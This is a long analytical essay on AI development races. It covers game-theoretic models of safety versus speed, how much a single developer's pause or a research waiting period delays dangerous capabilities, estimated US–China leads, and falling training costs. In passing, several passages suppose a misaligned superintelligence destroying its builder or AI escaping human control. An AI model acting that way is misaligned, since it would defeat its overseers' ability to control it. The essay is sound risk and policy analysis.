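If one of five bitterly opposed teams withdraws, the others become slightly more careful, and the risk falls from 80% to 75%. In a race of ten, one withdrawal lowers the risk by about one percentage point. In a race of two, it ends the race, and the remaining team can be completely safe because it has nobody to beat. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk more than removing two of them, which reduces it only to 67%.

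The percentages follow from the chosen values of *μ* and *e*, so they are not forecasts. But the pattern carries over to real developers, and the first few withdrawals from a crowded field achieve little. The earlier calculation with six developers gave a similar result, but it held each developer's risk fixed. Here the remaining teams choose their own risk, and they have almost as much reason to hurry as they did before the others withdrew.

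The payoffs also show why a team would stay in the race. With five teams and enmity of 1, each expects only 0.04, against 0.2 if all of them were completely safe. But a team that withdraws expects 0, because it places no value on a rival's success. With enmity of 0.5, a team in a race of five expects 0.24, and would expect 0.25 if it withdrew and the other four noticed and took more care. So the model favours staying in when teams place no value on a rival's success, but may not when they place some value on it.

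### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks and strong ones are more careful. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap in capability between it and the second team. This is the highest level at which the second team would not gain by undercutting it. When the top two are close, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

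With two teams, *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 33% if they know only their own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. With *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge. Ignorance is safest in both cases. In 2013 the three researchers thought that AI teams were effectively ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would achieve it. That is no longer a good description, because companies can test one another's products on the day of release, though not the models they keep in-house.

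The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their two-state version, a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where e is about 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit the result approaches that of Armstrong and his colleagues.

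In nearly all the cases modeled, races become more dangerous as leads become more decisive. Public knowledge of each side's capabilities is worse than private knowledge only when leads are very decisive. In the plotted case, it becomes worse when decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6, where a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95%. Below that level, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far away outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. The missile race of the late 1950s is a historical example. The United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

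People disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be. Leading models have often overtaken one another within months, which suggests that luck and timing matter and that a developer can survive being second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) could mean being left behind permanently. If developers believe him, they will cut more corners, whether or not he is right.

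### Later models and an experiment

Other researchers have changed what the competitors risk. In *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019), teams must take *W* steps to reach a final prize, where *W* is now a number of steps rather than a payoff. Safe teams pay a cost and take one step per round. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move *s* times as fast, where *s* is now a speed above 1, but they may lose everything in an accident. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), explains that two safe teams finish together and split the prize.

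If the final prize dwarfs every other payoff and carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams' incentives in this game depend on the risk of an accident. Below 33%, two careless teams do better per round than two careful ones, because the speed outweighs the danger to them. Between 33% and 67%, both would do better if both were careful, but each gains by being careless, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67%, a team with a careful rival does better by being careful too. A safety rule would help the teams themselves mainly in the middle range. This result cannot settle AI policy, because an accident in the game hurts only the careless team, while the catastrophe people worry about would hurt everyone.

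In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a critical number of firms in the model, competition keeps them racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. The effect of closing one firm therefore depends partly on how close the industry is to that number, which nobody has measured for AI.

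In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind leaned more toward the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. A laboratory game is very different from running a company, but the finding fits the worry that the most dangerous developer may be the one trying to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) qualifies this worry. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the developer that is behind isn't very capable, that developer holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

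### When rivals can respond

Most of these games have only one round of choices. In practice, a developer can slow down, watch what its competitors do and speed up again. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

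In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster comes from pushing the frontier further, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier advances no further than the point where the percentage gain in a firm's profits from a little more capability no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

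Competing firms may also keep going because each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop at once or both may race on. Faster detection of a rival's stop can then make matters worse for a while, because a firm that expects to learn of it quickly may wait for the rival to stop first.

In a second model by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing instead of keeping to the pace of safety research adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth, and that a rival's racing lowers that growth by 20. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below about 20% a year,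 the firms cannot sustain a slower pace. Between 20% and 40%, either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 40%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Those thresholds are high because the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. The economists note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about the wider losses. They also show that faster safety research and more patient investors make a slowdown easier to sustain. In one of their worked cases, in the middle range, a leader that slowed while its rival kept racing ended up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, so a modest change in incentives could have changed its decision.

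Holding back is harder when progress is hidden, because a company that can improve a model internally for months before its rivals see it can build up a lead before they respond. The economists therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. Armstrong and his colleagues reached a seemingly opposite finding because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to hurry. When firms can respond, knowing what a rival is doing lets them reward its restraint.

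### Is it really an arms race?

The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up safer or richer. Grace argues that AI may be different, because a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its builder too. In her version of an arms race, each side loses 1 by building weapons, and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other. She adds a 50% chance that, if either side builds, everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. The expected value is then −1 for building alone, −6 for each side if both build, and −10 for holding back while the other builds, so each side wants to do whatever the other does.

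The argument is stronger if each system carries its own danger. In the table above, only the first system to arrive could cause a catastrophe. If each system instead has an independent 20% chance of causing one, the risk is 36% when both developers build. A developer whose rival is building then expects a payoff of −32.4 from building and −26 from pausing. Pausing is best whatever the rival does, and with these payoffs that holds whenever the risk per system is above about 11%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions the same possibility in its discussion. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a much weaker reason to build if a second project adds to the danger instead of only changing who gets there first.

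Defenders of racing dispute the numbers. Hunter Ash, whom the same post quotes, argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that abstains has no way to retaliate. He thinks deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. In the simple game, that figure is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than victory would be good. Several heads of AI companies have named risks that would put them on the other side of the line. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

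A harder reply is that developers disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks the risk is 20% and B thinks it is 2%. B expects a payoff of 8 from building alone and will build regardless of what A does. A would have paused with a like-minded rival, but now it expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it doesn't, so it builds too, unless it thinks its own system would add to the danger. One confident developer is enough to end the pause, which is the unilateralist's curse again, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out. The same paper warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Disagreement about values would have the same effect as disagreement about risk. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post noted that an ageing leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might put a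 very high value on building it soon.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but dispute its assumptions. They argue that its advocates may overestimate the gains from winning, and wrongly treat the opponent's choice as fixed when racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Grace adds that safety research helps rivals too. In one of her examples, the rival spends nothing on safety, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. She finds that the first side should still put everything into safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race. She admits that her models are crude and that speed is the better choice under other plausible numbers.

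What each developer believes about the risk matters more than which game theory label fits their competition. Developers who think the risk is high are in something like a stag hunt, where each would stop if confident that the others would, so better information about their rivals could lead them to stop. Those who think the risk is low have a reason to continue even if everyone else stops, and changing their minds would require evidence about the risk itself.

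### Commercial and national pressure

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. They reinforce each other, but the stakes and the possible remedies differ.

Companies compete for customers, staff and capital, and a great deal of money now depends on the result. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in those shares. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading toward potentially record-breaking public offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Companies preparing to go public have to think about investors as well as rivals. The companies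 whose executives called for slower development in September 2026 were still under this pressure, and the employees' statement in July named "intense competitive pressure" as a reason no company could slow down alone.

Commercial losses are limited, however, and a government can change the rules for every company in its territory. If it makes them all slow down together, none falls behind a domestic competitor. Customers could also change companies' incentives. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the same reporters that AI companies might one day measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. But Amodei warns that commercial incentives can also produce a "race to the bottom".

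No authority can make both the United States and China slow down. The feared loss is also larger. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects might take risks that American companies avoid, or might succeed and let China dominate democracies militarily. In the first table, this makes losing worse, so a country needs more assurance before it stops. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, it means high enmity. With two competitors and *μ* = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero, so it matters a great deal how bad a rival's success would actually be.

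In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei has asserted this danger more than demonstrated it. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead would have to cover, and for how long, before it became military domination, since drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. He also points out that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet assumes in the passage on China that it would obey whichever state built it. An overwhelming American lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

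Companies have an incentive to present a commercial race as a national one, since a government that fears China is less likely to restrain them. This is a reason to examine claims about China separately from claims about market share, though the fear may still have some basis. Grace argues that if the United States would accept limits and hesitates only because China might not, then China is in a strong position to propose them.

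## How much time one developer's pause buys

A developer that pauses alone can delay a dangerous capability by no more than its lead, which is the time its rivals need to reach the point where it stopped. The same limit applies to a country that pauses while another continues.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading developer would build a system with some dangerous capability at time *T*, and its nearest rival would build one *L* months later. If the leader stops all work for *d* months and the rival continues as before, the leader builds its system at *T* + *d* and the rival at *T* + *L*. The pause therefore delays the capability's first appearance by the smaller of *d* and *L*.

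If a developer leads its nearest rival by eight months, a three-month pause delays the capability by three months and leaves the developer five months ahead. A twelve-month pause delays the capability by only eight months, because the rival then reaches it four months before the developer that paused. A longer pause would add no further delay.

The rival may also lose time because it has less to copy. If this slows the rival by *c* months, the delay is the smaller of *d* and *L* + *c*. The extra months add to the delay only when the pause is longer than the original lead.

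*L* is the lead over the nearest developer that keeps working. A company may be eight months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. If it pauses alone, the two-month lead limits the delay. The table gives the delay in months for some illustrative leads.

| Length of pause | One company pauses; nearest rival 2 months behind | All American companies pause; China 8 months behind | All American companies pause; China 8 months behind and loses 4 more by having less to copy |
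|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 24 months | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Pausing uses up a developer's lead. After the three-month pause, the leader has five months left for any later pause, unless it pulls ahead again. In the racing model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a leader also takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so a pause that ends in a close race may undo some of the safety it gained.

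The calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. A rival that sees a chance to win may spend more and arrive sooner, and one that also slows down will arrive later. The calculation also assumes that the leader actually stops, which matters a great deal for the steps Anthropic took in November 2026.

### How large the leads are

Researchers mostly estimate leads from released models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, by finding the values that best predict all the observed results. To measure China's lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within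 one point as equal.

This method measures the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The formula for a pause requires the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now or is about to build. The two gaps differ if the leader is speeding up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the score trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company, until they reached the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

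| Who is behind whom | Lag | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model behind best American model | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI, looking backward |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed model | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, looking backward |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | July 2026 | scaling01, looking backward on Epoch AI's index |
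| Kimi K3 behind American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | July 2026 | scaling01, looking backward on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Moonshot and Z.ai behind Mythos Preview | 8.6 and 8.8 months | Forecast made in July 2026 | scaling01, looking forward |

The figure in the second row depends on how strictly one defines catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. Epoch AI's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

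The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Kimi K3 looks about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

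The forecasts have wide ranges, with a 90% interval of 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai. The central estimate rose to 11 months when scaling01 used the trend for all leading Chinese models instead of the two companies' trends.

News reports often describe the gap as a percentage difference in scores. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from 9% in May. By October the figure had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. These percentages cannot be used in the formula because a small difference in score can represent a long time. On Epoch AI's index, for example, GPT-5.5 scores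 only about 5% higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier.

The American companies' leads over one another are so short that they are hard to measure. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took the highest score from Google in December 2025, Google regained it on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI took it back on 5 March. Each time the new leader was ahead by about a point, while the uncertainty on each score is several points. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April, had a score that the leaders had first passed two months earlier.

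These figures all rest on released models, and a company's best model may be one it has not put on sale. In April, Anthropic's newest general product, Claude Opus 4.7, scored slightly below a Google model from eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic had already launched the stronger Mythos Preview as part of its Glasswing project, and staff had been using a model of that name since 24 February, six weeks before the launch. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, higher than any model on Epoch AI's list. A rival that looked only at products on general sale would have thought Anthropic was two months behind when it was probably ahead.

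Epoch AI thinks its measured gaps are too small, partly because they leave out unreleased models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Both problems probably affect comparisons with China as well, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. On a reasonable reading of the evidence, one American company leads the next by a couple of months at most times, and the American lead over China is between five months and a year.

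### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks could use up most of a two-month lead.

Lifland's estimate is very different. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

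The main reason is that only the large pretraining run is delayed, so Anthropic's researchers can keep working on everything else. They can test new methods on small models, further train models that are already pretrained, and use existing AI to write code and run experiments. The chips meant for the large run can do some of this work. When pretraining begins in January, it will benefit from whatever the researchers learned in the meantime, so the model should be somewhat better than the one they would have started in November. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

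The *d* in the formula should be how long a pause sets back the developer's progress, which may be far shorter than the pause itself. A company that stopped all capabilities research for six weeks would lose close to six weeks of progress, while one that postponed a single training run may lose a few days.

The pause may have slowed Anthropic even less than that. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Another reader thought a fake pause unlikely, because Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose it.

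Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A six-week delay to a new product can cost a company a lot of revenue, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Lotz notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to protect its weights from theft, which could preserve a lead of several months. Lifland's estimate of two to three days does not include that benefit.

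### A waiting period before new models do research

Anthropic's other step concerns recursive self-improvement. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

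Lifland estimated how far such waits would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research by matching the best human AI researchers, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar estimate for superintelligence, which would come later than both.

| What the wait delays | Estimate by | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
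|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates fit together fairly well. If the lower end of Lifland's 3.5 to 5 months is for the 60-day wait, that estimate is about 106 days, compared with Gould and Bostock's 126 days for a more distant milestone. But the agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up once AI does the research.

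In both estimates, the delay is longer than the wait itself. Researchers would normally use each new model right away to speed up work on the next one. The wait means they always use slightly older AI, and the lost progress adds up for as long as the rule lasts. The delay is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind.

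As a rough calculation, suppose that better AI doubles the speed of AI research every twelve months. Researchers who must wait 60 days for each model would then work about 11% slower, at the speed they would have had two months earlier. If the speed doubles every four months, the same wait would make them about 29% slower. A 14-day wait would slow them by about 3% and 8%, respectively. If research ran 20% slower throughout, work that would otherwise take eighteen months would take four and a half months longer, which is close to the detailed estimates.

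By the same arithmetic, a much longer wait would slow research much more. The nine months that the AI Futures Project had suggested in August would slow it by about 40%, assuming a twelve-month doubling time. The project also notes that such a rule has the most effect when AI progress is fastest, so someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development has little reason to object to it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and that a 14-day wait delays each generation by the full 14 days. The total delay is 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, because he generously assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits. He considers even this hopelessly inadequate. He thinks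 a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

These numbers depend on assumptions that favour the waiting period. For the 60 to 90 days, Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps it up for the whole period of rapid progress, but an experiment may end sooner. If Anthropic waits and its closest rival does not, the wait delays the capability's first arrival by at most Anthropic's lead over that rival. If Anthropic is not ahead, the wait may not delay it at all.

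The underlying forecast is very uncertain. In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. Both versions assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year, regardless of AI progress. Both also include "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and judging their results. In the AI Futures Project's model, this skill improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

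ronbodkin keeps that rate for judging whether a method that works in a small experiment will also work at full scale. But he lowers it to 0.5 for judging whether better test results mean a model that is actually more useful, since AI has fewer clear signals to learn this from. That change alone moves the date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The difference is 20 months, about five times what a 60-day wait is supposed to buy. The forecasts are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting when anything will happen, and even the comparisons would change if research sped up much less than the AI Futures Project expects.

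### Slowing down without losing to China

A company can gain more time if its American competitors slow down too, since what matters then is their lead over China. Amodei wants democracies to set the pace of AI together, but he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This implies that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over those states.

In September, Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

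Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but his own estimate of the lead over China, 6 to 12 months, allows a year at most, and probably less. The 60-day wait would supply about four months, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his pacing proposals would not provide the time he hoped for. His September plan also included an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which could remove the limit set by the lead altogether, and he supports export controls on technology for China, which could lengthen the lead. Lifland complains that the November essay contains little about international coordination, although Amodei applauds the hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

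In August, the AI Futures Project put the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need approximately a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies rely on American models and methods. In the formula, this makes *L* four to eight months and *c* another four to eight, so a one-year American pause could delay the first arrival by about a year.

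This estimate of *c* is a judgment based on indirect evidence. scaling01 found that measured progress had been faster in China than in the United States since sometime between August and October 2025, even though American companies had more computing power. Possible explanations are that Chinese companies copy, that companies in second place can see which directions work, that Chinese developers concentrate on the abilities the benchmarks test, and that the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese companies. Of these, only copying and seeing which directions work would let an American pause slow China much.

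Followers would also lose the benefit of copying only gradually. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models, and would run out of things to copy only as they caught up. After that they would have to make advances themselves, which may take longer than copying did. American companies could also reduce copying without pausing, by making their models harder to distil. That would lengthen *L*, but Chinese companies would then lose less from a pause, so one cannot simply add the benefits of the two measures together.

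Theft could make the American lead much shorter than any estimate from benchmarks. The AI Futures Project believes American companies are far from able to keep a determined state out of their systems. If China could steal a model soon after an American company trained it, *L* would be close to zero, and building more capable models quickly would give China the same capabilities almost at once. The project therefore thinks the United States might end up further ahead if it slowed its work on capabilities while hurrying to improve security. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its six-week delay.

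The project does not think the United States would have to accept defeat if China kept going, because American companies could start again once China came close to overtaking them. The government would have to know how close China was, but a state project could keep its best models secret for longer than the roughly six weeks between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and its launch. Restarting also takes time, so the United States would need to end its pause before using up its whole lead.

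When a developer uses its lead to slow down also matters. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive slowing should begin now, but all are confident that it should begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, which their median estimates put between 2027 and 2030. They expect most of the danger to come after that point, when safety researchers would also have more capable AI to study and to help them. But if a government waits until then, officials may change their minds, or AI may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that software engineering has been fully automated.

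## The falling cost of building a given AI capability

A developer that pauses may face new rivals by the time it resumes, because training a model to any given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If the cost of building dangerous AI falls in a similar way, a growing number of others will be able to build it even if today's leading companies stop.

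### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and better data

Chips do more work for the same money each year. For the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI training, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. On top of this, newer chips can do arithmetic with fewer digits, which made some training up to ten times cheaper.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to build a given capability. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute that capability needs with the best known methods. If a new network design reaches the same score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Researchers can measure efficiency by training models with old and new methods and comparing them, but this is expensive, so they usually do it at small scale. They can also use the results of models that others have trained to track how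 much compute it took to reach similar scores in different years.

Developers also save compute by improving the training data and by training the model further after pretraining. They filter web text more carefully, or have a strong model write examples for a weaker one. DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Teaching models to reason at length before they answer improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run. These gains are the hardest to track, because companies publish little about the compute they use after pretraining.

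Benchmark scores do not show whether an improvement came from algorithms or data, so Epoch AI calls the two together "software progress". Most published estimates of algorithmic progress also include some gains from data.

### The eight-month estimate

The most widely used figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in the same collections of text. They began with a scaling law, in which a model's prediction error *L* depends on its number of weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

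*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

They then assumed that better methods make each weight and each piece of text more useful over time. The formula therefore uses "effective" values of *N* and *D*, which grow exponentially with the date even if the real values stay the same. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add up to a single rate for compute. In the best fit, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounded to eight months, this means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The computing power that a dollar buys takes about three times as long to double.

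The figure describes pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models existed. Over nine years it implies a 22,000-fold saving, but Ho and colleagues never observed a saving that large between any two models in their data. They also warn that some methods help only in large training runs, and that their work is not good evidence that a tiny model could match a much larger one by using every modern method.

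### Newer estimates are higher and less certain

Several later figures are close to the original one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports Amodei's 2025 guess that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running models instead of training them, and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Algorithms contributed a factor of about 3 after adjustments for competition and cheaper chips.

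Estimates that use a wider range of tests and capture some of the training after pretraining tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their main estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the fall could be from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models they used to estimate how much extra compute improves capability.

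Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which campaigns for a worldwide halt. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median and about 57 in a weighted average. The factors for single levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year, reflecting how few models each line rests on. As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the compute.

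A reader objected that a few wastefully trained models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed Grok 3 and the other model suspected of this, and the average fell to 44 times while the median stayed the same. The reader accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks. Even so, the reader forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year for one capability level. Overall, Scher guesses a fall of 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI guesses 10 times, with a range of 2 to 50.

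Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce a capability that somebody already has. Catch-up is usually faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Catch-up is the right measure for how many developers could build something that already exists, but a poor guide to how soon anybody will build something new, because distillation cannot take a model much beyond the one it learns from.

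### Small developers gain less from new methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a better method probably does not save everyone the same proportion of compute, although a yearly rate implies that it does. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Even with generous allowances for methods they could not test, they estimated that progress since 2012 had cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of less than 100, whereas the earlier trend implied a factor of 22,000.

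They attribute most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. The more compute a run used, the larger the transformer's advantage became. It was about 8 times at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one, and they calculate it would be 352 times at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023. With other improvements, the total saving at that scale reaches about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the saving over the whole period may have been only about 20 times, less than the saving from cheaper chips.

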